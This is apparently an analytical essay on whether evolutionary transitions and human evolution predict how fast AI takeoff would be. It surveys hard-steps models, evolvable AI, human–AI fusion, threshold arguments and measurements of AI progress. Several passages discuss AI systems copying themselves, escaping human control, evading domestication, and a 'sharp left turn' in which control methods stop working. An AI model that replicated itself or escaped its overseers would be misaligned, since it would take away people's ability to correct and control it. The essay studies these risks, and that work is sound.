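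Even with language included, the biologists' list does not follow Korotayev's curve. The time from the first insect colonies to language covers between ten and eleven halvings, so at one event per halving there should be about ten transitions between them, but the list has none. Modis's list has ten in that period, including the first orangutan, the split between chimpanzees and humans, and the domestication of fire. Nearly all of his milestones from the last 28.5 million years concern apes and humans. The steady acceleration across this period comes largely from following our own lineage in increasing detail.

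### Why improbable steps should be evenly spaced

One theory of evolutionary timing predicts no acceleration. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years. If intelligence usually evolves much faster than stars age, we should have appeared much earlier. If it usually takes about as long as a star lasts, two unrelated processes happen to have the same timescale, which he thought unlikely. He therefore favoured a third possibility, that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. Most planets would then never produce observers, and the few that did would have to do so before their stars died.

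Carter explained the long wait by what are now called hard steps, evolutionary events so unlikely that the expected waiting time for each exceeds the time *T* that a planet stays habitable. Suppose that intelligence requires *n* hard steps in a fixed order.

1. Each step has a constant, very small chance of happening in any year once the previous step has happened.
2. Because the chances are so small, no part of the available time is much more likely than any other. If all *n* steps happen before time runs out, every possible set of *n* dates is about equally likely.
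3. On average, *n* random dates divide the time *T* into *n* + 1 equal parts. Each step therefore takes *T*/(*n* + 1) on average, and the same amount of time remains after the last one.

Making a step ten times harder makes success ten times rarer, but hardly changes when the steps happen in the cases that succeed. Robin Hanson has used an analogy with picking locks to explain this. Suppose a thief has one hour to open three locks that normally take 10, 100 and 1,000 hours. The thief almost always fails. In the rare successes, each lock takes about 15 minutes on average, and about 15 minutes remain. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by Hanson and colleagues, adds that easy steps still take about their usual time.

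Carter's later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), shows that the most likely dates of the steps, like the average dates, are evenly spaced. The estimated number of steps depends on how long the Earth will remain habitable. Carter first proposed one or two, when he expected the biosphere to last about as long as the Sun. Researchers now expect complex life to have only about a billion years left, which suggests more steps.

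The most popular candidates fit the prediction fairly well. Mills and colleagues reviewed eight publications and selected five steps: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals and humans. The intervals between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. With five steps and 5.2 billion habitable years, the model predicts an average of 0.87 billion years.

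This agreement has the same weakness as the accelerating lists, which is that people chose the events. Even after Mills and colleagues merged similar steps, the lists in the eight publications ranged from two to nine steps. Some researchers have also used even spacing to identify hard steps, which makes it less useful as a test. Mills and colleagues add that the major transitions cannot serve as a list of hard steps, since many had no part in human origins. Still, people looking for improbable steps can find even spacing in the same history where people looking for milestones find acceleration.

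A short run of shrinking intervals would not refute the hard-steps model either. Equal spacing holds only on average, and any given three intervals would fall in decreasing order by chance one time in six.

Catastrophes could make shrinking intervals more likely. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, modelled disasters that undo earlier steps. If complex life is more vulnerable than simple life, later steps have to follow one another quickly or a disaster will undo them. Planets where these steps come slowly rarely produce observers. Intelligent beings would therefore tend to find that the intervals in their own history had shrunk, even though the chance of each step had not risen.

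An acceleration produced by observer selection would give no reason to expect the next transition soon. Observers can see only histories that led to their own existence, which favours quick steps before they appeared but has no effect on what happens afterwards. If the next transition were also a hard step, the expected wait for it would be longer than the Earth's habitable life, regardless of the earlier intervals. AI is unlikely to be a hard step, because engineers are working towards it deliberately, but in that case the hard-step model would not predict when it will arrive.

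### Environmental conditions as the clock

Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. An innovation might appear only once in the record because other lineages that evolved it died out. Or the first lineage to evolve it might have taken the available resources, or changed the environment so much that no other lineage could evolve it. For example, photosynthetic organisms added oxygen to the air, which destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had begun.

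On this view, each innovation became likely once the Earth offered suitable conditions, and slow changes in the planet determined when that happened. Oxygen is the main example. Mills and colleagues estimate that people need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and that open fires need about 88 percent. The atmosphere reached such levels reliably only about 400 million years ago, when more than 90 percent of the Earth's history had passed. So humans could not have evolved much earlier, however likely their evolution was under the right conditions.

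Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested part of this idea before Mills and colleagues published it. They changed their hard-steps model so that two late transitions were impossible until oxygen rose and land vertebrates appeared. Quick transitions then became more plausible, but the model still assigned more than 60 percent probability to intelligence having less than a one in a trillion chance of evolving. This result depends heavily on the starting assumptions, which allowed expected waits as long as 10 billion billion years, because the fossil dates cannot distinguish a very unlikely step from an astronomically unlikely one.

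In The Space Review's *Evolving intelligent life took billions of years*, Mills and colleagues suggest testing the hard-steps model against the alternative by working out when the Earth first became suitable for each innovation and how many times each one evolved. An innovation that appeared soon after conditions allowed it, or more than once, was probably not a hard step. They do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model.

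If environmental conditions set the timing, past intervals mostly measure how long the atmosphere, oceans and land took to change. When an environmental barrier disappears, several lineages may evolve similar innovations at about the same time, as seems to have happened with complex multicellular life. This would tend to produce clusters of innovations separated by long gaps. The intervals would shrink steadily only if the barriers happened to disappear at a steadily increasing rate. A forecaster could not extend that sequence to AI without showing that the conditions AI needs, such as computing power and electricity, follow the same schedule as the planet's earlier changes.

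## How the speed depends on what kind of transition AI would be

We might be able to estimate the speed of AI takeoff from a specific proposal about how AI would become an evolutionary transition, but not from the dates of past transitions. Evolution cannot run faster than the slowest part of its cycle of copying, variation and selection, so we need to know what would do the copying and what would do the selecting.

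Major transitions include processes with very different cycles, so calling AI one does not settle how fast its takeoff would be. Once the bacterial ancestors of mitochondria lived inside a host cell, they spread only as fast as the host's descendants did, whereas language spreads through learning. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* finds a similar contrast within human culture. Many tools change slowly through small modifications, while practices borrowed from other groups can transform a population's conditions of life within a few generations.

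Biologists have mainly proposed two ways AI could become an evolutionary transition. AI systems might undergo selection themselves, or humans and AI might fuse into a unit that reproduces as one.

### Evolvable AI with and without human control

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made the case for selection among AI systems in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They ask when AI would become evolvable and distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, humans decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In the ecosystem scenario, AI systems compete in an open environment, the systems that spread best become common, and human control erodes.

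Breeding of this kind already happens. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to do programming tasks. It picks one agent, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the new version on a set of coding problems.

The best examples of an ecosystem come from much simpler software. In Tierra, which Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago, self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time without being given a goal. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, parasites soon appeared that saved work by taking what they needed from their neighbours. Resistant hosts followed, and then parasites of the parasites.

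Breeders can select for ability, but an open ecosystem selects for whatever spreads. Tierra's parasites succeeded by doing less work, so AI systems that copied themselves freely might become common without becoming more capable, which would not be a takeoff in Bostrom's sense. But open competition can also produce new abilities. In AVIDA, another platform for digital evolution, competition between hosts and parasites repeatedly led to more complex functions.

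Losing control of AI would not necessarily make it improve faster. A laboratory can test a batch of variants and keep only the best, while in an ecosystem a slightly better variant spreads gradually. Breeding may therefore produce more improvement per generation. AI could still improve faster overall in an ecosystem if generations were much shorter or far more variants competed at once.

### Why AI might evolve faster than organisms

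Müller and colleagues expect AI to evolve faster than living things do, for reasons that apply in both scenarios. One reason is that AI can inherit acquired traits, a feature of digital information that Gillings and colleagues compared to Lamarck's theory. A trained AI model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so copying the weights also copies the learning. *Instrumental succession* compares even a model's initial training to this kind of inheritance, because the model learns from text that people wrote and picks up language habits they acquired during their lives.

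Inheriting acquired traits spares each generation from relearning everything, but it does not shorten the original learning, which may take months of computing for a large model.

AI systems can also reuse ready-made components. Developers can add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour, or merge the weights of models that different teams trained. Bacteria similarly take up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria. Open Forum explains that a language model might also predict which function it needs and find existing code for it.

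Borrowing saves time because different lineages can work in parallel. Suppose an improvement requires ten components that each take a year to develop. A lineage that evolved them one after another would need ten years. If ten lineages each developed one and then shared them, all ten would be ready after a year. Making them work together would still be difficult, since an adapter trained for one model usually does not fit a model with a different structure.

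Finally, AI can produce variation by design. Most random mutations are useless or harmful, so organisms must go through many of them to find an improvement. An AI system that understands code can propose changes that are likely to help.

Suppose, for example, that developers can test 100 variants at once, and each round of tests takes a week. If one random variant in 1,000 is an improvement, they will wait about ten weeks on average to find one. If an AI system designs the variants and one in ten is an improvement, the wait falls to about one week. Improvements are then a hundred times more common among the variants, but the first arrives only ten times sooner because developers must still wait for a round of tests to finish. Progress would be faster if they could combine the ten or so improvements from each round, but they would have to test the combinations too.

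*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) considers systems that write their own successors. A well-known theorem in biology relates the speed of adaptation to the amount of genetic variation in a population, but it assumes that mutations have little effect. A single round of redesign could change an AI system so much that the theorem would not apply. The paper instead models AI evolution as a one-way path through an endlessly branching tree. Each program proposes descendants, and humans decide which to run. In this model, people cannot choose what an AI system proposes, but they can slow the process by taking longer to decide, as long as they control the computers.

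None of these mechanisms has a stated rate. In HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Steels calls the potential speed "deeply alarming" but gives no figure. The April paper also acknowledges that humans still maintain AI systems, and that experiments in open-ended self-improvement are run in closed test environments. The mechanisms are good reasons to expect AI to need fewer generations than organisms for a comparable change, but how long each generation takes depends on training, testing and access to computers.

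### Boudry's reply and the dispute over timing

Boudry agrees that uncontrolled selection among AI systems would be dangerous but thinks it is further off than Müller and colleagues suggest. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine* had already compared AI to domesticated animals, whose breeders favour obedience and usefulness over selfishness. Boudry applied this argument to evolvable AI in a July 2026 letter in the *Proceedings*.

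In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of the letter, Boudry points out that humans chose the coding problems that determine which agents reproduce in the Darwin Gödel Machine. He considers the system a breeding programme, however inventive its agents become. Müller and colleagues had argued that openly available models are harder to control, because many users can copy and modify them and select for whatever they want. Boudry replies that this is still breeding. Thousands of people bred dogs without any central plan and produced many kinds of dog rather than one selfish kind.

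This disagreement matters more for danger than for speed. Thousands of people modifying open models can try more variants than a single laboratory with one person's resources, whether or not we call those people breeders. How quickly someone finds an improvement depends partly on how many people are trying, while their goals determine which traits improve.

Müller and colleagues also doubt that domestication can last, because developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might eventually help it evade control. Farmers, by contrast, bred cows for milk, which did not help the cows escape. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. Chess programs are weak evidence about AI agents, though, because they can only choose moves on a board, while an agent may be able to write software and use the internet.

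In their published reply, Müller and colleagues argue that even careful breeding can fail because, as AI systems become more complex, developers can judge them only by their behaviour, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite evidence that current AI systems can copy themselves, though they do not attribute this to evolution. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that judging by behaviour is nothing new, because breeders knew nothing about genetics for most of history.

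Boudry expects selfish drives to emerge only after very many generations, but his figures range from thousands to millions. At one generation an hour, 5,000 generations would take about seven months and a million would take 114 years. AI systems that designed their own variants might need fewer generations. His argument therefore does not guarantee a long delay once uncontrolled copying has begun. It better supports the claim that present AI development is far from uncontrolled copying.

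Müller and colleagues do not give a date either, and they advise caution about any timescale. They acknowledge that AI may only be taking the first steps towards an ecosystem.

The two sides agree that escaped, self-copying AI would be hard to eliminate, because any imperfect countermeasure favours the variants that survive it. Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and thinks escaped AI could threaten human survival only if it improved too quickly for defenders to respond. On this view, something other than evolution would have to make takeoff fast for the worst case to happen, so the prospect of AI evolution does not by itself show that takeoff will be fast.

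*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes checking AI systems for the parts of an evolutionary loop. These are the ability to create new copies without human help, changes that persist from one copy to the next, a way of generating variation, pressures that favour some variants, and access to outside resources such as computers. It also proposes that developers record the descent of prompts, memories, adapters and merged models. These records would let researchers measure the length of a generation instead of guessing it.

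### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute, considers a transition in which AI does not have to evolve on its own. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) argue that growing dependence between people and AI could lead selection to act on the two together. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes a possible future in which humans supply reproduction and energy while AI handles information.

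For that to happen, human–AI pairs would have to differ from one another, produce new pairs and pass on their combination of traits. Humans reproduce, but their AI devices do not. In 2023 Rainey argued that a simple rule could solve this problem. Whenever a child received an AI device, someone would copy onto it the contents of a parent's device, including what the device had learned from living with that parent. The child would then inherit both the parents' genes and an AI shaped by the family. If some pairings led to more surviving children than others, natural selection would favour them.

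Rainey calls an outside arrangement of this kind a scaffold and illustrates it with an experiment on two strains of bacteria, one glowing red and one green. Researchers grew mixtures of the two in 60 wells. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 mixtures closest to equal parts red and green, used each to start two new ones, and discarded the rest. After 35 rounds the selected mixtures still contained both strains. When they chose the survivors at random instead, the faster-growing green strain took over every time.

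The experiment shows that selection on pairs can overcome competition between the partners. The pace depends heavily on generation length. The 35 rounds took 70 days, while 35 human generations of 25 years would take 875 years. After the 35 rounds, the bacteria still stayed together only because the researchers kept selecting them. Rainey expects further selection to produce bonds that last without outside help, but he bases this on theoretical models.

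The new kind of unit could therefore originate as quickly as institutions allowed. A government could pass an inheritance rule within a year, and children could start receiving their parents' AI soon afterwards. Selection would then take many human generations to change how well the human and the AI worked together.

Rainey expects people to become dependent on AI rapidly, because AI can learn from its user and respond in real time. People can come to rely on a technology within a few years, but this changes their habits rather than their inherited traits. Similarly, Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that a navigation system remains an external aid even when people can't perform a task without it. Shi finds that AI already commonly supports human thinking, but that nobody has shown that a person and an AI share a single, lasting system of thought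 and memory.

The way companies distribute AI also works against fusion. A company that replaces its model every six months will do so 50 times in one human generation. If each update gives every customer the same model and erases what the old one learned, families have no distinctive AI to pass on. Inheritance could survive if personal memories and settings carried over, but the more companies standardise AI, the less variation there is between human–AI pairs for selection to act on. Rainey similarly argues that people and their gut microbes would evolve as units if mothers passed the microbes on at birth and none moved between people later.

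Mergers can still bring sudden changes. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?*, an account of a September 2026 working group, describes the merging of organisms into new forms of life as "turbo-charged" evolution. A merger can combine, in one event, abilities that two lineages took a very long time to develop. Integration is a separate process that happens later. The bacteria that became mitochondria lost most of their genes after joining their host, and only as the host's descendants reproduced.

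Rainey's 2026 follow-up, *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, adds routes that do not depend on families. AI systems might form their own evolving lineages and enter partnerships with people, as separate species do with each other. Or AI might remain a persistent infrastructure that changes the conditions of human evolution without reproducing. This last route would not create a new individual in the Darwinian sense, and Rainey thinks today's large language models broadly fit it.

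The transition might happen faster through businesses. They vary and compete, but they do not normally produce offspring that resemble them. If a company stored its routines, training methods and decision rules in an AI system, someone could create a descendant company by copying that system to a new site and recruiting new staff. Selection could then act on businesses and their AI together. These businesses would hire people instead of waiting for them to be born, so human reproduction would no longer limit the speed of the transition.

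### The slowest step on each route

The earlier calculation for algae can be used to compare these routes. When a variant rises from 1 percent to 99 percent, its ratio to the alternatives increases by a factor of 9,801. If that ratio grows by 10 percent in each cycle, the rise takes about 96 cycles. If it doubles in each cycle, as it might under very strong selection, the rise takes about 13 cycles. The cycle lengths in the table are illustrative assumptions.

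| Route | Likely slowest step | Assumed cycle | Rise with a 10 percent advantage | Rise if the ratio doubles each cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open replication of AI systems | Obtaining computers to run more copies | 1 day | About 3 months | About 2 weeks |
| Market selection among businesses built around AI | Finding out which businesses succeed and founding new ones from them | 2 years | About 190 years | About 27 years |
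| Inheritance of AI within families | Raising children until they have children of their own | 25 years | About 2,400 years | About 330 years |

The figures cover the rise, not the delay before it. They also describe competition among units of the same kind, so the first row does not mean that AI could take over the economy in two weeks. Self-copying programs could replace one another quickly while occupying a tiny share of the world's computers. To grow further, they would need more machines, and people might delete the programs. If they filled every computer they could reach, their growth would depend on how fast people built new computers.

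Market selection could also be much faster than the table suggests, because successful methods can spread without anyone starting a new business. A competitor can buy the same AI system or imitate the company that uses it, and customers can switch to a better model in a day. Developers can also replace an entire product line after one good test instead of waiting for gradual selection. In these cases the slowest step may be training a model, checking that it works or reorganising the business that uses it.

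Faster spread of this kind weakens the case for calling the result a new individual. A human–AI fusion needs the partners to share a line of descent, but software can spread fastest when it moves freely between lines. When any company can buy another's AI, useful traits no longer stay within a line of descent, and the company becomes less like an organism. Families also become less like organisms when everyone receives the same update.

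We can therefore infer little about the speed of AI takeoff from whether AI counts as a major transition. AI passed down through families would most clearly meet the narrow definition, since it would produce a new unit that reproduces as a whole, but this route is the slowest. AI that improves in laboratories and reaches people as a product might not meet that definition, yet it could transform the economy long before selection had noticeably changed any human–AI lineage.

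## What the rapid rise of humans shows

Humans changed the world mainly through what they learned, without selection first having to change their bodies. Language is the only transition on the biologists' list that depended on intelligence, so it is an obvious precedent for AI. Our ancestors' brains changed over a few million years in ways that look modest. Within roughly another hundred thousand years, people had farms, factories and spacecraft, while chimpanzees, our closest living relatives, had none. If small changes in brains led to such a large gain in power, small improvements in AI might do the same.

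### The threshold argument

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make this argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that human and chimpanzee brains have the same main structures, and that human brains have no extra part for engineering. The wiring differs somewhat, but the main visible difference is that human brains are three or four times larger. Human brains grew gradually, yet a huge gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees opened quickly by evolutionary standards.

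Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. If each split causes 0.99 further splits on average, the reaction shrinks to less than 1/20,000 of its original size after 1,000 rounds. If each causes 1.01, it grows about 21,000-fold. The physical process is the same in both cases, and a little more uranium can turn the first into the second. Smooth progress in AI could therefore change its effects suddenly.

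They admit that nobody knows what took humans across such a threshold. It might have been communication, abstract thought or a mixture of abilities that all had to be good enough. So they cannot say how close AI is to its own threshold, which might be different. AI models have learned language and science from human writing from the start, so those abilities may not cause a jump. Better long-term memory or the ability to build better AI might cause one.

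Greater size alone is unlikely to cause a sudden jump in AI ability. According to the supplement, OpenAI's language models grew from 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to an unofficially estimated 1.8 trillion in four years. That is about five fourfold increases in a row, each proportionally as large as the increase from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's. The models became far more useful, but no single increase opened a gap in ability like the one between chimpanzees and humans.

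Yudkowsky had already argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that brain size explains little. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if making the brain four times larger had been enough to turn *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, into a modern human, evolution would probably have needed much less time. He attributes most of the difference between the two to improvements in how the brain processes information.

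Yudkowsky also finds evidence in the brain's energy use, which is about 20 percent of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 percent. If extra thinking is worth little, selection should favour a smaller brain and leave the spare energy for other organs. Human ancestors instead evolved larger brains, so better processing must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. He also sees no sign that each improvement took ten times as long as the last.

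This is good evidence against sharply diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. But Yudkowsky concedes that we can infer very little from it about the size of the returns, and it is as consistent with a steady rise in ability as with a threshold.

### What natural selection favoured

Christiano answered the argument in the 2018 essay that defined slow takeoff by economic doublings. He argued that selection among chimpanzees did not mainly favour making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could go unused for millions of years. Such abilities could improve very quickly once they began to help our ancestors survive and reproduce.

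Selection also acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to the next generation even if their group gains a lot. But AI developers try to make each system more useful than the last. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to increase fairly smoothly, although other features of AI may change abruptly. On this view, an AI system at the chimpanzee stage would be worth far more to the economy than a chimpanzee, because developers would have shaped it for useful work from the start.

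*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* objects that evolution moves in small steps. If small steps produced a rapid gain in intelligence, some small changes in design must have large effects, whatever selection favoured at the time. Developers could come across such changes too. They can't measure intelligence directly, so they train AI on substitutes such as games or specific tasks, and might be surprised by what else improves. The essay treats human evolution as weak evidence for sudden progress.

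A reader replied below the essay that selection for general intelligence may have begun very late and then made steady progress, which would look sudden only on an evolutionary timescale. Both accounts predict a long period with little change followed by a quick gain, so it is hard to tell them apart using the broad history of human evolution.

### Whether chimpanzees were close to culture

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's reply. He estimated a 50 percent chance that simple changes could have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI.

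In Ngo's account, Christiano's reply holds only if both answers are yes. If the answers are independent, the chance that both are yes is 15 percent. But Ngo's condition about developers is stricter than Christiano needs. Developers could miss many improvements and still make steady progress, as long as no missed improvement mattered as much to AI as culture did to humans.

Ngo considered three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture.

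| Explanation | Ngo's estimate that it matters most | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is not very useful without better general and social abilities | 40% | AI could become much more useful once other abilities improve |
| Selection did not directly favour cultural skills | 45% | Developers could avoid a similar jump by selecting for useful skills throughout |
| Cultural skills are too complex to evolve without those other abilities | 15% | AI could gain some skills quickly once it has what they depend on |

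In support of the view that culture is useful only to species with other advanced abilities, Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately skills are copied. If each attempt to copy a skill succeeds with probability *p*, the average length of a chain of transmission is

1/(1 − *p*)

The chain lasts two steps if *p* is 50 percent, ten if it is 90 percent, twenty if it is 95 percent and a hundred if it is 99 percent. A species that slowly became better at copying would gain little at first and a great deal later, without any large mutation. But the change would be less abrupt for culture as a whole, because the species would copy easy skills reliably long before difficult ones.

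Selection may have neglected cultural skills because they need more than one participant. Language is useless to a speaker without a listener, and a listener may be deceived. Ngo is not fully persuaded, since many animals evolved altruistic behaviour despite similar problems, perhaps by starting with relatives. He still thinks this explanation is the most likely, because he can imagine chimpanzees acquiring useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of strong artificial selection.

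People can also overlook important ideas for a long time. Many AI researchers dismissed neural networks, the basis of today's AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their book *Perceptrons*. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could help chimpanzees.

A discovery made later might have a larger effect, because an idea that gave a small benefit on old hardware could give a large one on new hardware. This depends on whether ideas and computing power strengthen each other. If more computing power can instead make up for a missing idea, its steady growth would smooth out progress. Ngo was very uncertain but thought it increasingly plausible that the two strengthen each other.

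He also gives a reason to expect smoother progress in AI than in animals. A wild animal needs a full set of abilities to survive, but people can supply whatever an AI system lacks. For example, a program that writes good code but plans badly is still useful to a programmer who can plan. This protection against sudden change weakens as people leave more of the work to AI.

Ngo ended up only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff. He noted that even the continuous takeoff Christiano predicted was much faster than any mainstream forecast.

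### Learning that outlives the learner

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, made a different objection in 2023. He was responding to Soares's idea of a "sharp left turn", in which AI suddenly becomes much more capable across many fields and its developers' methods of controlling it stop working. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* summarises Pope's four-step explanation of the human case.

1. Animals learn throughout their lives, much faster than their species evolves.
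2. When an animal dies, nearly everything it learned disappears, and its offspring inherit mainly its genes.
3. Humans became good enough at teaching and imitation for much of their knowledge to survive them.
4. Each generation could then build on what the last had learned, so progress sped up even though individual brains had not suddenly improved.

Pope illustrated the difference in speed with rough figures. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the species' genes once. Even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning reaches the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. The comparison treats one brain adjustment as equal to one generation of selection, so it gives only a sense of scale.

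AI developers do not waste learning this way, because a trained model keeps what it has learned and developers put most of their computing power into a few large training runs rather than billions of short ones. Pope therefore sees no comparable gain available to AI from ending such waste. He still thinks a fast takeoff is possible if AI speeds up AI research or collects useful new data much faster than human scientists do, but he would judge those possibilities by studying AI, not human evolution.

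Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training but thinks Pope's account is incomplete. Cultural progress requires people to produce and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Language models were already good at sharing ideas. In early 2025, however, the public models could not permanently correct their own knowledge as they worked, so they could build on a new idea only within a single session or after developers retrained them. Byrnes therefore thinks a major change could still come when AI can do all three.

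Mathematics is a partial exception, because an AI system can search for proofs and improve by having a program such as Lean check every step. Byrnes was more interested in subjects such as economics and military strategy, where people must often judge whether an idea makes sense without such a check.

Byrnes expects the change to be more gradual than a single training run and suggests it might take a couple of years, which would be a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition. He bases this estimate on his view of how AI will develop, not on the dates of human evolution.

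Yudkowsky considered a version of Pope's objection ten years earlier, when he asked whether the benefits of communication were a one-time gain. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he answered that humans may have captured only a small part of them. People need years to teach a difficult skill, whereas AI systems might copy it perfectly or make thousands of copies of an expert. He also asked why printing had changed civilisation so much if speech and writing had already provided most of the benefit.

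He acknowledged the opposite possibility, that going from no accumulation of knowledge to a little matters more than going from a little to almost perfect accumulation. This is hard to settle with the copying formula. More accurate copying always makes chains longer, but a chain of 10,000 steps is no better than one of 1,000 if people replace the skill with a better one after ten steps.

Another answer is that nobody knows enough about the origin of culture to be sure of Pope's explanation. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* cites Jan Kulveit, who points out that researchers disagree about which innovation was decisive. It may have been symbolic language, accurate imitation or new social structures. Some animals learn by imitating their parents, so some knowledge passed between generations before humans existed. This uncertainty weakens Pope's claim that AI has no similar jump ahead, but it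 also makes it harder to use human history to predict one.

### Delay, rise and what remains of the argument

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, stresses that the human leap came long after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, and that it has unfolded gradually, accelerating in recent centuries. Early humans probably had about the same potential to learn mathematics and science as people today, but nobody could teach them these subjects. Byrnes likewise assumes that people 100,000 years ago were about as intelligent as people now.

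The changes to the brain therefore took several million years and mostly came before the transition spread. On the rough dates used earlier, the delay for language then lasted about 95,000 years, and the rise has lasted about 10,000 years so far, with industry present for only the last two or three centuries. The claim that a small change in brains quickly made humans dominant leaves out the delay, which was more than nine times as long as the rise.

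Yudkowsky and Soares write that hominids took millions of years to get halfway to the Moon and two days to finish the journey. The image is a vivid warning against waiting for obvious signs of danger, but the two days cover only the flight in a finished spacecraft. People became able to build one about 10,000 years after farming began.

AI might have a much shorter delay. Early humans had to accumulate knowledge from almost nothing, and their populations were small. AI systems start with much of what people have written down, and developers can run many copies at once. AI could still be held back if it lacks, for example, reliable memory, access to laboratories or permission to act. We can't infer from the human delay how long those would take to arrange.

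If Christiano and Pope are both right, the human case provides little evidence about whether small improvements in intelligence usually have large effects. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that they do. If the human leap was certain in that case and had only a 25 percent chance otherwise, learning that it happened raises the estimate to 80 percent. But if selection pressures and the loss of learning at death made the leap certain either way, the estimate stays at 50 percent. The two objections therefore remove evidence for a fast takeoff without providing evidence for a slow one.

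The human case shows that a group's power can grow enormously while the ability of its individual members barely changes. If babies born 100,000 years ago and babies born today were raised in the same conditions, they might score about the same on an intelligence test. It would therefore be useful to measure whether AI systems can keep, share and build on what they discover, as well as how well a single system performs a task.

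## What measurements of AI progress and adoption add

AI developers and outside evaluators now measure how fast AI systems improve and how much AI research the systems can do. These measurements cover only a few years, but they are far more direct evidence about takeoff speed than fossils are. So far they show rapid and probably accelerating gains inside AI companies and much smaller effects on the rest of the economy.

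### How suddenly AI could take over AI research

People still direct most AI research, but AI may gradually do more of it until progress depends mainly on AI. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), a rough note from a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, defines when this transition starts and ends. By its definition, the transition starts when 1 percent more AI workers would speed up progress more than a tenth as much as 1 percent more human researchers would, and ends when they would speed it up more than nine tenths as much.

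Between those points, the ratio of the two effects grows ninefold. The transition would take about ten months if the ratio doubled every three months, and about 16 years if it doubled every five years. Forethought considers anything from months to decades possible, and expects the length to differ among three feedback loops.

| Feedback loop | Main time lag | How easily AI could take over the work | Initial speed-up |
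|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves software | About three months to train a leading model; less for later refinements | Most easily, because the tasks are virtual and there is plenty of data | Speculative estimates of 2 to 20 times |
| AI improves chip technology | Many months to bring a design into factories and make enough chips | Less easily, because the tasks are more varied and there is less online data | Highly uncertain; perhaps 2 to 4 times from an AI chip designer that thinks 100 times as fast as people |
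| AI and robots build more chips | Years to build new factories | Least easily, because most of the work is physical | Probably the smallest |

The software loop will probably come first. A leading laboratory has a few hundred people working on software research, and Forethought thinks AI could quickly provide the equivalent of millions. These AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments and training runs to finish. But if the software loop greatly improved AI, the other two loops might start very suddenly.

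### Whether AI ability is growing faster

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many AI tests into one scale. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen in a straight line, by about 14 points a year, since September 2024. That month, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year.

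In a separate analysis of four measures of ability, Epoch AI found strong evidence that three had sped up since 2023. Two straight lines, one for each type of model, fitted best. This suggests that progress sped up once and then continued steadily, whereas a hyperbolic trend would keep getting steeper. But several steepening curves also fitted individual measures well, so the data do not rule out continuing acceleration.

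The latest scores are above the straight line. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief*. The line, which starts at the first reasoning model's score of 137 and rises 14 points a year, would have reached about 167 by then, so the record came roughly six months early. Claude Fable 5 had scored 162 in June. If the two scores are on exactly the same scale, that is a gain of about 28 points a year. But Epoch's margin of error for the June score is about three points either way, and one record is not enough to establish a new trend.

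The index also has no natural unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement. Suppose the longest task an AI system can complete doubles every six months. A chart of task length in hours curves steeply upwards, while a chart of its logarithm is a straight line. Both charts are correct, so whether progress is "accelerating" depends partly on which quantity we care about.

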